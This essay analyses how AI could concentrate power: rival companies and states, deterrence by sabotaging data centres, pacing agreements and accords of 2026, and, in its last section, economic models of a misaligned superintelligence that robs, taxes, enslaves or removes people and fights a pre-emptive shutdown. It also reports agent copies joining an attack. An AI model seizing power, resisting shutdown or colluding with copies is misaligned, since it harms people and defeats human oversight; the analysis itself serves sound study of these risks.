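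Faster research doesn't necessarily lengthen the leader's lead in time, but it can widen the gap in ability. Suppose a rival reaches every level of ability six months after the leader. The leader's AI will be about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's if ability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. A 64-fold advantage might be enough for the leader to sabotage the rival, buy up the chips it needs or take its customers. The leader would have to do so before the rival caught up by stealing or imitating its methods.

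The third mechanism concerns organisation. Large companies and armies waste effort because people misunderstand orders, pursue their own careers and hide mistakes from superiors. Carl Shulman argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) that copies of one digital mind could trust one another far more than people do, and might accept deletion for the good of the group. Shulman was writing about software copies of human brains, but the argument could also apply to copies of an AI. A company staffed by such copies could grow much larger before it became unmanageable, and could absorb rivals that a human company would struggle to run.

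Copies may not cooperate so smoothly. Thompson cites the economist Joshua Gans, who argued in 2018 that a superintelligence might hold back from seizing everything because it could not control the AI systems to which it delegated the work. The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence on both sides. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 had joined the attack, while the rest had not. Copies that think alike will also tend to make the same mistakes, so a rival that learned to deceive one of them might be able to deceive them all.

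## The case that several actors can keep order between them

If no AI company or state pulls ahead of the rest, several strong ones will keep competing, and people will need protection from all of them. Nobody above the rivals could provide it, so it would have to come from customers and workers who can leave, rivals who can retaliate, or limits the rivals agree to keep.

### Leaving for a rival

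The economist Charles Tiebout made the best-known argument about exit in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). He pointed out that people reveal how much they want a public good when they choose where to live. Other economists had thought a government could never learn this, because people who expected to be charged according to how much they said they wanted the good would understate it. A family that cares about schools moves to a town with good schools and high taxes, while a couple who would rather keep their money choose a town with lower taxes. A town that taxes heavily and provides little loses residents and the taxes they paid.

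Tiebout was open about how much this assumes. He assumed that people can move freely, know what every town offers, and have many towns to choose from. He also assumed that they live on dividends, so they needn't stay near a job, and that nothing one town does helps or harms the residents of another.

A business that buys AI can often move more easily than a family can. Suppose a firm gets £100 of value a month from an AI system and pays £30 for it. A rival sells an equally good system at the same price, but switching would cost the firm the equivalent of £10 a month. Its supplier can raise the price to about £40 before the firm leaves. Without a rival, the supplier could charge almost £100. The rival therefore protects the firm from most of that increase, even if the firm never switches.

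Researchers can leave too, and losing one may hurt a company more than losing a customer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice as a result. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. Researchers' bargaining power may also be shrinking, because a company loses less when a researcher resigns if AI can do more of the research.

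Countries have fewer choices than firms. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks because of American export controls. A foreign government that relied on them could have turned to another American company, but the American government could have restricted that company's exports too. To protect itself against this, a country needs suppliers under different governments, or an open-weight model and enough chips of its own to run it.

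The assumption that is hardest to apply to AI is that one town's choices don't affect another. Customers leave a company when it harms them, but most victims of an engineered pandemic would never have been customers of the company whose model helped to make it. Some customers may even prefer a company that skips safety tests, because its models come out sooner. Competition for customers can then use up the shared margin of safety faster.

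Courts can partly correct this by making companies pay for the harm they do to outsiders. Carelessness would then raise a company's costs and give its customers a reason to leave. Amodei wants any new AI law to preserve this liability. But a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of damage, so it has too little reason to avoid a disaster of that size. Unlike most customers, researchers may leave a company because of the harm it could do to outsiders. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and some want to stop training new ones.

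### Platforms that learn from their users

Exit can fail even when harm to outsiders isn't involved. Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab (2022), in *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces*, model two platforms that recommend things to users and learn from how well the recommendations turn out. Each platform picks a learning method, and each user then joins one platform. The platforms want as many users as possible. (The methods are called bandit algorithms, after the slot machine, and have nothing to do with Olson's bandits.)

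With a single user, competition gives that user the best service any available method could provide. With many users, a platform's quality also depends on how many people it learns from, so a large platform can keep its users even if its method is worse.

Suppose a thousand people use a platform and each gets a benefit of 7. A rival's method would give each of them 10 if they all moved, but someone who moved alone would get only 6, because the rival would have just one person's data to learn from. Nobody wants to move first, so everyone stays. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that when platforms keep their data to themselves, users in this example could end up with any benefit from 6 to 10. Competition guarantees them only the 6 that the best method could give a lone user, because a platform that already has everyone needs to offer no more than that to keep rivals out.

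Making the platforms share their data removes this advantage but creates a different problem. For example, a platform that recommends restaurants has to send some users to untried ones. Each user benefits when other people take the risk of a bad meal, so users favour a platform that experiments less on them and learns from its rival's customers. Both platforms respond by experimenting too little. In the cases Jagadeesan and colleagues construct, users get less than the best possible result whenever the two platforms choose the same method.

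Users in the model can't switch platforms after choosing one, and the platforms don't compete on price. Real AI customers can try a new supplier for one task before moving the rest of their work. AI companies also learn a great deal from text that their rivals can obtain too, so a newcomer starts closer to the leader than in the example. That would change if progress depended mainly on records of how people use each company's systems. A large company could then keep its customers without treating them especially well.

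### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states can do more than customers to restrain a state that wants to dominate others. In Hobbes's account, kings kept their subjects reasonably safe by facing one another with forts and spies. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a similar arrangement for AI, called mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return. A state that tried to gain lasting dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

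Rivals have two reasons to sabotage a state's attempt to build a dominant AI. If the state loses control of the AI, everyone is in danger, and if it keeps control, its rivals are at its mercy. They could secretly degrade a training run, attack the computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues think these projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so the superpowers already face this threat from each other, whether or not anyone planned it.

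They reject a voluntary halt because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt, and no side could check that the others had stopped. Like Katzke and Futerman, they also reject an American project to build superintelligence first, because China could detect it and would not wait passively for it to succeed.

The threat deters only if it is likely enough to be carried out successfully. Suppose a state values dominance at V and would lose C if its rivals wrecked the project. Let p be the chance that they notice and wreck it in time. Trying has an expected value of (1 − p)V − pC, so the state holds back if

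p > V/(V + C)

If dominance is worth as much to an actor as it would lose through sabotage of its project, the probability of sabotage, p, must be above 50% to deter it. If dominance is worth nine times as much, p must be above 90%. Belief in superintelligence therefore makes deterrence harder, because it raises the value an actor places on dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues list several measures that would help keep the standoff stable. States should tell one another which actions would provoke which responses, put data centres far from cities, and let others see enough of them to know what is happening inside. The threat to sabotage a project must also be believable, which means that rivals would rather accept the risks of sabotage than let the project finish.

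Critics have doubted that rivals could detect a bid for dominance in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies watching chips and buildings may miss a decisive advance in algorithms. Hendrycks and colleagues are most worried about what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems develop the next generation without human researchers. But a data centre would look much the same from above before and after AI took over the research. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a recursion might compress ten years of progress into one. At that rate, a developer would make ten months of progress in each month that its rivals failed to notice.

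Intelligence agencies can also raise false alarms. Suppose a real bid for dominance happens in one year out of fifty and they always detect it, but they also mistakenly report one in 5% of the other years. About seven alarms in ten would be false, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary research.

In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), the RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr question the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, but sabotage would come before any attack, might hit a harmless project, and could start the war it was meant to prevent. The state that ordered a strike on a data centre might see it as limited, while the state that was hit might see it as the start of a larger attack.

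Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that frightened states will consider sabotage whatever anyone recommends, so it is better to agree on thresholds beforehand. That is a good reason to set up the hotlines and inspections, though it doesn't show that the standoff would last. The inspections would also make an agreement easier to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues think states will break treaties that aren't backed by force, so the threat of sabotage may be more useful as a last resort for enforcing a treaty than as a substitute for one.

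Even a stable standoff would protect states only from one another. A government that no longer needed its people could mistreat them without threatening its rivals, and the rivals would have no self-interested reason to interfere.

### Governing a pasture without an owner

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed that people who share a resource can sometimes manage it without an owner or a ruler. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she compared communities that had kept pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation canals productive, some of them for centuries, with others that had failed. She shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, largely for this work.

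The Swiss village of Törbel is one of her examples. A rule dating from 1517 forbids villagers to send more cows to the shared mountain pasture in summer than they can feed through the winter. Each family's winter fodder comes from its own land, which limits its herd without anyone measuring the grass. Neighbours can easily count the cows going up the mountain. An official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half the fine, so he had a reason to check.

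Ostrom found eight features that the long-lived arrangements tended to have, and called them design principles.

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people the rules affect can take part in changing them.
4. The people who watch for breaches are users themselves or answer to the users.
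5. Penalties start small and grow if someone keeps breaking the rules.
6. Users have a quick, cheap way to settle disputes.
7. The government lets them make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small groups run local matters inside bigger ones.

These principles describe what successful communities had in common, so following them doesn't guarantee success. The communities were also small and stable. Villagers in Törbel knew one another and expected their grandchildren to graze cows on the same meadow. AI companies, by contrast, keep secrets, and their investors may expect the industry to look completely different in five years.

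But there are far fewer of the most advanced AI companies than there are families in a Swiss village, which should make an agreement easier to reach. Snidal's argument that a small group can provide a public good supports the same conclusion. Whether the companies would keep the agreement depends on how patient they are and how soon they would notice cheating.

### How patient the rivals must be

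In the herding example, a herder alone on the pasture would graze a herd of 0.5 and earn 0.25. If n herders agree to keep the total at 0.5 and share it equally, each earns 1/(4n).

A herder who cheats while the others keep their word does best by grazing (n + 1)/(4n), which earns him the square of that number. Suppose everyone notices at once, and nobody ever cooperates again. From the next season, he earns 1/(n + 1)² a year, as he would have without an agreement. If δ is his discount factor, keeping his word pays at least as well as cheating when

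1/(4n) ≥ (1 − δ)(n + 1)²/(16n²) + δ/(n + 1)²

Both sides are averages over all seasons, with later ones counting for less. Solving for δ gives

δ ≥ (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n)

| Herders | Each earns by agreement | Cheater earns once | Each earns afterwards | Lowest discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.141 | 0.111 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.063 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.098 | 0.040 | 0.61 |
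| 10 | 0.025 | 0.076 | 0.008 | 0.75 |

With four herders, one who breaks the agreement gains 0.035 once and then loses 0.0225 every season after that. He does better by keeping it if he cares about next season at least 61% as much as this one. Most businesses are more patient than that from one year to the next, so several rivals could keep such an agreement without a ruler.

The herders may not notice cheating at once. If detection takes k seasons, the cheater collects his extra income k times, and δ^k has to reach the number in the table. With four herders and a delay of four seasons, the lowest discount factor rises from 0.61 to 0.88. A shorter season doesn't help if detection takes just as long in months, since the cheater then gets away with it for more seasons.

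The agreement also weakens if the herders think the grazing may soon end. Suppose each has a discount factor of 0.9 but sees a 40% chance every year that there won't be another season. He then values the next season 0.54 times as much as this one (0.9 × 0.6), which is barely enough to sustain the agreement between two herders and too little for four. AI companies that expect one of them to win outright within a few years are in a similar position. They also have a reason to cheat that the herders lack, because cheating might make a company the winner.

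Permanently ending cooperation is a harsh response to one breach, and it would hurt everyone who carried it out. The communities Ostrom studied mostly began with small fines. Small fines also allow for mistakes. This matters in AI because outsiders may be unable to tell a deliberate breach from an accident during a test. But a small fine deters a company only if it expects to be around to face larger fines for later breaches.

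### The pacing proposals of 2026

Appeals for restraint achieved little before 2026. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months. Felstead (2026) notes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed it, but no company paused because none could be confident that the others would follow.

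*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter published in July 2026, addressed that difficulty. According to Fortune, it called for ways to verify that a slowdown was happening and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time. It also called for countries to coordinate in building the tools. In the herding example, these proposals concern how soon the herders would notice a cheat and whether any herder could stay outside the agreement.

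In September, Amodei adopted the letter's phrase for a plan in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, nearly the same access as employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments and would report incidents, much like the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

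OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the general direction. Others distrusted Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He doubts that the industry should police itself. The Toda Peace Institute objects to starting with a closed group of democracies because a pandemic or an out-of-control AI system would cross the group's borders, and excluded countries would be hard to inspect and would have little reason to regard the rules as legitimate.

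By early December, the evaluators were the most concrete result. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. thezvi thinks the companies are doing something useful but haven't given the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Limited access weakens the mechanism where it matters most, because an evaluator who sees only part of a training programme may take longer to find a breach in the rest.

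Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker page hostile to the plan, reports that Amodei called this delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. It also says that Google released four new models between mid-October and 18 November. No agreement required Google to wait, but this meant that Anthropic was holding back while a competitor carried on as usual. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei regards such measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

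In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked for a law that would, among other things, make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. On the same day, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and for companies to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Ya Libnan notes that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

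Asking for a law means admitting that the companies can't keep order on their own. One company that refuses can endanger everyone, and the others have no good way to punish it. If they skipped their own safety tests in response, they would hurt the public as well as that company. A government can fine one company without the others having to lower their standards, so order among companies may depend on a government strong enough to enforce it. Governments have no such enforcer for their agreements with one another.

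### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

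The promises had no dates until 3 December, when officials met the companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company should have an internal team and an outside auditor monitoring the safety of its models by the end of December. By the end of January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls, and a board committee should aim to have reviewed its compliance. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that companies face no penalty for missing a date.

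The accord's membership is reasonably broad, since it includes most of the leading American companies. Its monitoring is weaker, because each company hires its own auditor, who would answer to that company rather than to the other companies or the public. None of the December milestones limits how fast a company may train or release models, so a company could meet all of them and still race. The accord may make a later agreement easier to check, but in December it was too early to tell because the first deadline had not passed.

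### Washington and Beijing

The American and Chinese governments announced an AI dialogue in September 2026. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), provide for an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The next exchange was due in November, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that it would use the White House's preferred name, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue".

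Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement included the agreement. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

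A channel for reporting incidents could still help with deterrence. If an American AI system attacked Chinese computers by accident, American officials could tell China it was an accident before China treated it as an act of war. The channel would do much less to restrain either country's AI projects, because neither government has publicly accepted a limit on them that the other could check. An unwritten promise to keep humans involved in military decisions would be especially hard to verify, since a commander could approve whatever a machine recommended and still count as involved.

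The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the summit, the American government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) says analysts expected the new curbs to test the détente. Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist" regulation of AI. In the herding example, cooperation is easiest to sustain between two patient herders, but each must believe that the other is not about to take the pasture.

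### When an agreement becomes a cartel

The arithmetic of sharing a pasture also applies to companies that sell the same product. Herders who agree to limit grazing let the grass recover, but companies that agree to limit sales raise prices for their customers. Both agreements are stable under the same condition, so we can't tell from an agreement's stability whether it protects the public or exploits it.

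American law restricts such agreements for this reason. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to restrain trade together, and courts usually treat an agreement to limit output as illegal regardless of its purpose. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks very much like one. Companies could each decide to pause on their own at little legal risk, but then nothing would hold them to it. If they promised to pause, notified one another, allowed inspections and punished cheats, the pause would be more likely to last, but a prosecutor could more easily prove an agreement. Separate contracts with a shared auditor, who would decide when each company must stop, would be easier to defend but might still count as a joint limit on output.

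Arguing that a pact improves safety might not protect AI companies from antitrust liability. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about catastrophic AI risks, since they fall mostly on third parties. Few company lawyers would want to test this in court, because a winning plaintiff could collect three times the damages. By November 2026, Seul, Kully and Serafino had published advice for AI companies on limiting their legal risk, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

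Some critics think the companies want the cartel. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says that Amodei's plan imposes fixed costs that only large companies can absorb. If compliance costs £50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns £50 billion, and all the revenue of one that earns £50 million.

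Amodei's proposed law would apply only to companies at the frontier, which partly answers this objection. A small company that adapts existing models would be exempt. But a newcomer that wanted to compete with the leaders would bear the full cost of compliance just as it became a threat to them.

Slower AI progress could also spread power more evenly among the companies already at the frontier and make it harder for one to dominate, because a six-month lead would mean a much smaller gap in ability. Whatever limits the pace could also make it harder for new companies to join them.

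The details of an agreement would show which effect was likely to be larger. A rule that delays a model until it passes a safety test reduces a risk to outsiders. A rule that sets prices, divides up customers or limits safe models mainly benefits the sellers. It also matters whether newcomers can join by meeting published standards or existing members can refuse them. If the members decided who could buy chips or train a large model, and no government could overrule them, they would together be a dominant actor.

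Felstead would prefer Congress to require companies to stop at specified thresholds. Companies obeying such a law would not be conspiring, and they would no longer choose the limits themselves. Freedom Bunker reports an objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, that this moves the danger to the regulator. An agency that could stop any company's training run would hold a good deal of power, and large companies would try hard to influence it. But unlike a private cartel, it would answer to courts and an elected legislature for as long as they could still overrule it.

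## When the AI system itself is the predator

Some of the people running a company or government that abused its AI might worry about prison or about what their children thought of them. An AI system with its own goals might have no such worries. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025, revised June 2026), Thompson works out how such a system would treat people if it cared nothing for them but wanted something they make. His example is a superintelligence that needs zinc to make paperclips. He considers four cases: people can punish the system, they can only flee to a rival, they can do neither, and the system deals with them only once. He argues that people need not lose everything in any of these cases.

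### When people can punish theft

The system can buy zinc or steal it, and stealing is cheaper. If it steals, the government can punish it or ignore the theft. Punishment can harm people too, since shutting down a data centre might also cut off hospitals that rely on it. Suppose a theft would do people 10 units of harm and punishing it would do them 4. The system expects punishment, so it buys the zinc. If punishment would do 15 units of harm, people would be better off tolerating the theft, and a system that knew this would steal. Small thefts would therefore often go unpunished, as shoplifting does.

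The system doesn't need human values for punishment to deter it. Thompson thinks almost any goal gives it a reason to give up as little as possible for its materials, and reliable punishment means it would lose more by stealing them than by buying them. He applies the same reasoning to fraud, blackmail and pollution.

Lawyers and AI safety researchers have doubted that people could punish a superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026), a paper on whether AI could be a legal person, points out that licences, liability and sanctions all require someone who can enforce them. A superintelligence might foresee every attempt or manipulate the officials in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn of AI catastrophe, that an AI that kept improving itself could become much more capable before people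 had time to react. A plan to punish it would therefore probably fail in the long run. Thompson accepts this for systems far stronger than any government, and relies on punishment only for "moderately powerful" ones.

Even then, the power to punish can provoke a fight. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a game in which people either trust an AI or shut it down pre-emptively, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would lose by fighting, trust and cooperation can last. If it would gain or break even, conflict is the only equilibrium, because people expect a fight and strike first. An AI that expects people to attack it also has more to gain from fighting. Thompson's government punishes only theft, so an honest system has nothing to fear from it. A real company might shut down an honest system because it had a better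 one, in which case honesty would protect the system less.

### Rivals that people can move between

Now suppose that no government can punish the system, but equally strong systems rule neighbouring territories. People it robs can move some of their capacity to make zinc to a rival's territory, much as families in Tiebout's model move between towns. The system may therefore prefer to skim, which means taking little enough that people stay.

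Let S be what the system gains in the year it takes everything. T is what it gains each year if it takes a moderate share, and s is what it gains in each later year if it has already robbed people and driven some of them away. As before, δ is its discount factor. Skimming for ever is worth T/(1 − δ), and stealing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose S is 100, T is 30 and s is 5. Stealing brings in an extra 70 this year but loses 25 every year after that. The system skims if δ is at least 70/95, or about 0.74.

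People will flee only if the rival would take less from them. Thompson assumes it would, perhaps because it is kinder or has less use for zinc. If every system robbed newcomers, nobody would gain by moving.

Skills and small machines can move, but mines and farmland can't. The system might also stop people from leaving, as East Germany did by building the Berlin Wall in 1961, after more than 2.5 million people had left for the West. Thompson's system never closes its borders, though a ruler strong enough to ignore every government presumably could.

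It is also unclear what would count as an AI system's territory. A system that can break into computers on another continent can rob people there without ruling them. For Thompson's argument to work, each system would have to defend its own people's networks against all the others.

The systems might also collude. Suppose two systems each rule half the population, and each can take 30 a year if they compete for residents or 60 if they agree not to. A system that broke the agreement by offering slightly better terms could attract everyone and collect nearly 120 for one year, after which both would take 30 a year. Each system does better by keeping the agreement if δ is at least two thirds. In this example, any system patient enough to skim when it has to compete is also patient enough to collude. Thompson recognises this danger and treats colluding systems as a monopolist.

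In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner doubt that several AI systems would stay equally strong. (P(doom) is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction.) Unlike a person's abilities, which can't be copied into another brain, software can run on all the hardware its owner controls. Growiec and Prettner expect small differences in intelligence to grow as each system gains computing power and improves itself, so one may eventually dominate the others.

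### A single system with no rivals

A monopolist still loses by stealing, because people who have lost everything have little reason to mine more zinc. Thompson uses the same inequality, but s is now what the system can take each year from people who have mostly stopped trying. A patient system taxes people instead of robbing them. This is Olson's stationary bandit with an AI system in place of the king, and Thompson calls it a "rational autocrat".

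Thompson concedes that people might get nothing in return for the tax, and that the system could enslave them. But he argues that torture reduces output, so a patient slave-owner would provide food, healthcare and education where these paid for themselves. That protection depends on how costly slaves are to replace. Some Caribbean sugar planters in the eighteenth century worked people to death because buying another person from Africa cost less than raising a child.

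Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can keep backups and has no natural lifespan. But Olson's condition about secure tenure implies that it must also expect to stay in power. Suppose the system values next year's zinc at 0.99 of this year's, but sees a 30% chance that a rival or a newer model will replace it by then. Its effective discount factor is about 0.69, and it does better to steal now.

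A system that could grow very quickly might be impatient too. If it could double its factories every year, a tonne of zinc today would be worth two tonnes next year. In the example, stealing becomes the better choice once the system's investments return more than about 36% a year, assuming people's output doesn't also grow. Growiec and Prettner think a fully automated economy could grow nearly as fast as computing hardware, which they put at 20–30% a year. That would make the discount factor between 0.77 and 0.83, only just high enough to save people.

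Some researchers want to make AI safer by building systems that care only about the near future, because such systems would have less reason to seek power or resist being switched off. Thompson warns that this could backfire because patience is important. A system with no interest in next year would compare only the immediate payoffs, 100 and 30, and choose 100.

Both sides could be right, because Thompson starts with a system that already has overwhelming power. Suppose that getting this power takes effort worth 20 now and lets the system steal 100 in five years. With an annual discount factor of 0.95, the theft is worth 77 today, so the system makes the effort. With a factor of 0.5, it is worth about 3, so the system doesn't. Short-sightedness may therefore make a system less likely to seize power but more destructive if it gets power some other way, such as people giving it control of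 an army.

Thompson also suggests that a monopolist might encourage investment by limiting itself, for instance by fixing the tax rate or promising a hearing before it seized anything. But nobody could enforce these limits, as with Olson's ruler.

### Payment in advance

In the worst situation Thompson considers, a system can rob people only once. This could happen if many superhuman systems each had a weak claim to the same people's zinc, so that none could count on taxing them later. Because the system would steal any large stock of zinc, people produce only enough for themselves. The system must then either ignore them or pay them now for zinc they will make later.

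Suppose trade is worth E to the system, ignoring people and doing something else is worth I, and β is the system's discount factor over the time it waits for delivery. The system pays in advance if βE ≥ I. If E is 20 and I is 15, β must be at least 0.75. People deliver what they promised because otherwise the system will take what little they have.

Thompson borrows this from the economist Peter Leeson, who wrote about trade with armed caravans in nineteenth-century west-central Africa. Villagers there stored few goods, so raiding them wasn't worth much, and traders from the coast often paid them in advance for ivory or beeswax.

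Producers don't have to organise a strike for this to work, because anyone who expects theft has a reason not to produce a surplus. But eight billion people couldn't easily go back to producing only for themselves, since modern farming needs fuel and fertiliser that somebody else makes. People also can't withhold things that already exist, such as land and power stations.

The system could also force them to work. Thompson is right that it can't take what doesn't exist yet, but it can hold a hostage until somebody makes what it wants. In the 1890s, agents of the Congo Free State held women captive until the men of their villages brought in enough rubber. Thompson discusses slavery elsewhere in the paper but leaves forced labour out of this model.

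### Why Thompson and Olson rank rivals differently

Thompson says people do worse in each of these situations than in the one before, so he ranks rivals above a monopolist. But Olson ranks a stationary bandit above roving ones. They disagree less than they seem to, because they have different rivals in mind.

The rivals Thompson describes hold separate territories, and people can leave the territory of a rival that takes too much. Olson's roving bandits all raid the same villages, so moving to another village wouldn't help.

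Olson's roving bandits look more like the systems that can rob people only once, and Thompson, like Olson, ranks those below a monopolist. (Thompson's payoffs don't clearly support this ranking. He gives people who receive payment in advance the same payoff as people who trade freely under the law, which is better than paying a monopolist's tax.) Having several AI systems might therefore help or harm people. If the systems could all reach the same people through the internet, Olson's ranking would be the better guide.

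### When people use more than they produce

A system that wants zinc might also want the land, water and electricity that people use. This is the main objection to Thompson's argument, and his own formula shows how much damage it does. Let R be what those resources would be worth to the system each year if the people were gone. Removing everyone would bring in S once and R every year afterwards, so R replaces s, and the system spares people only if

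δ(S − R) ≥ S − T

With S at 100 and T at 30, as before, the required discount factor rises quickly.

| Yearly value of the freed resources (R) | Lowest discount factor at which people are safe |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.88 |
| 29 | 0.99 |
| 30 or more | none below 1 |

Once R exceeds T, no degree of patience protects people, and greater patience makes removing them more attractive. If R is 35, removing people brings in an extra 70 in the first year and an extra 5 in every later year. That is worth 115 to a system with a discount factor of 0.9, and 565 to one with a discount factor of 0.99. People might still survive if they could inflict losses greater than that, for instance by sabotage, but the more patient system would accept much larger losses.

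Rivals wouldn't help either, because a system that gains from losing its people has no reason to keep them, and a rival with the same needs has no reason to take them in.

Thompson's reply relies on comparative advantage. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, an essay about whether the idea fits a world of strong AI, quotes a definition of it as "who can do a thing better relative to the other things they can do". Someone who is worse than everyone else at everything can still have a comparative advantage in whatever they are least bad at.

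Thompson expects a superintelligence to leave zinc to people and spend its own time on something like interstellar engineering, because both sides would gain from trade. Suppose an AI system can make either 100 kg of zinc or one chip design in an hour, while a person can make 1 kg of zinc in an hour and would need 1,000 hours to design a chip. The system gives up 100 kg of zinc for each design, and the person would give up 1,000 kg. If they trade one design for 500 kg of zinc, the system gets five times as much zinc as it could have made in that hour, and people get the design for 500 hours of work instead of 1,000.

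But the person also has to eat. Suppose the land and power that keep her alive could instead run a machine that makes 3 kg of zinc an hour. She still has a comparative advantage in zinc, but the system would get more zinc by replacing her with the machine. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky points out that the usual arithmetic assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist. Horses can still pull carts, but that doesn't always pay for their hay. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

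Yudkowsky also argues that people can't count on a superintelligence to leave them the resources they use just because it would be rich. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so for a system that could collect all of it, leaving Earth its share would be like a man with $170 billion giving away $77. Yudkowsky points out that rich men don't generally give $77 to anyone who asks. People could offer something in exchange, but they would have to make more from Earth's share of the sunlight than the system could.

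People's output might also fall because they couldn't afford good tools. *Wages under superintelligence* argues that if a superintelligence gets more output than people do from every unit of capital, it will outbid them for machinery. Workers would then earn only what they could make with their bare hands, even as the economy grew quickly. In Thompson's formula, T would shrink, so R would not need to be very large to exceed it.

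One argument on Thompson's side is that people might be useful in ways nobody has thought of yet. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* compares people to bees, which humans look after because they pollinate crops. A superintelligence might look after people too, or at least leave them alone in case they became useful later. This would add something to T. But a few thousand people might be enough to keep that option open, so the argument gives little reason to expect that everyone else would be spared.

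Thompson also considers a system that needs nothing from people and harms them only as a side effect. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the more reason they would have to pay. They would also need to have something worth more to the system than the resources they were using, which is again the requirement that T exceed R. People are unlikely to meet that requirement if the system needs nothing from them.

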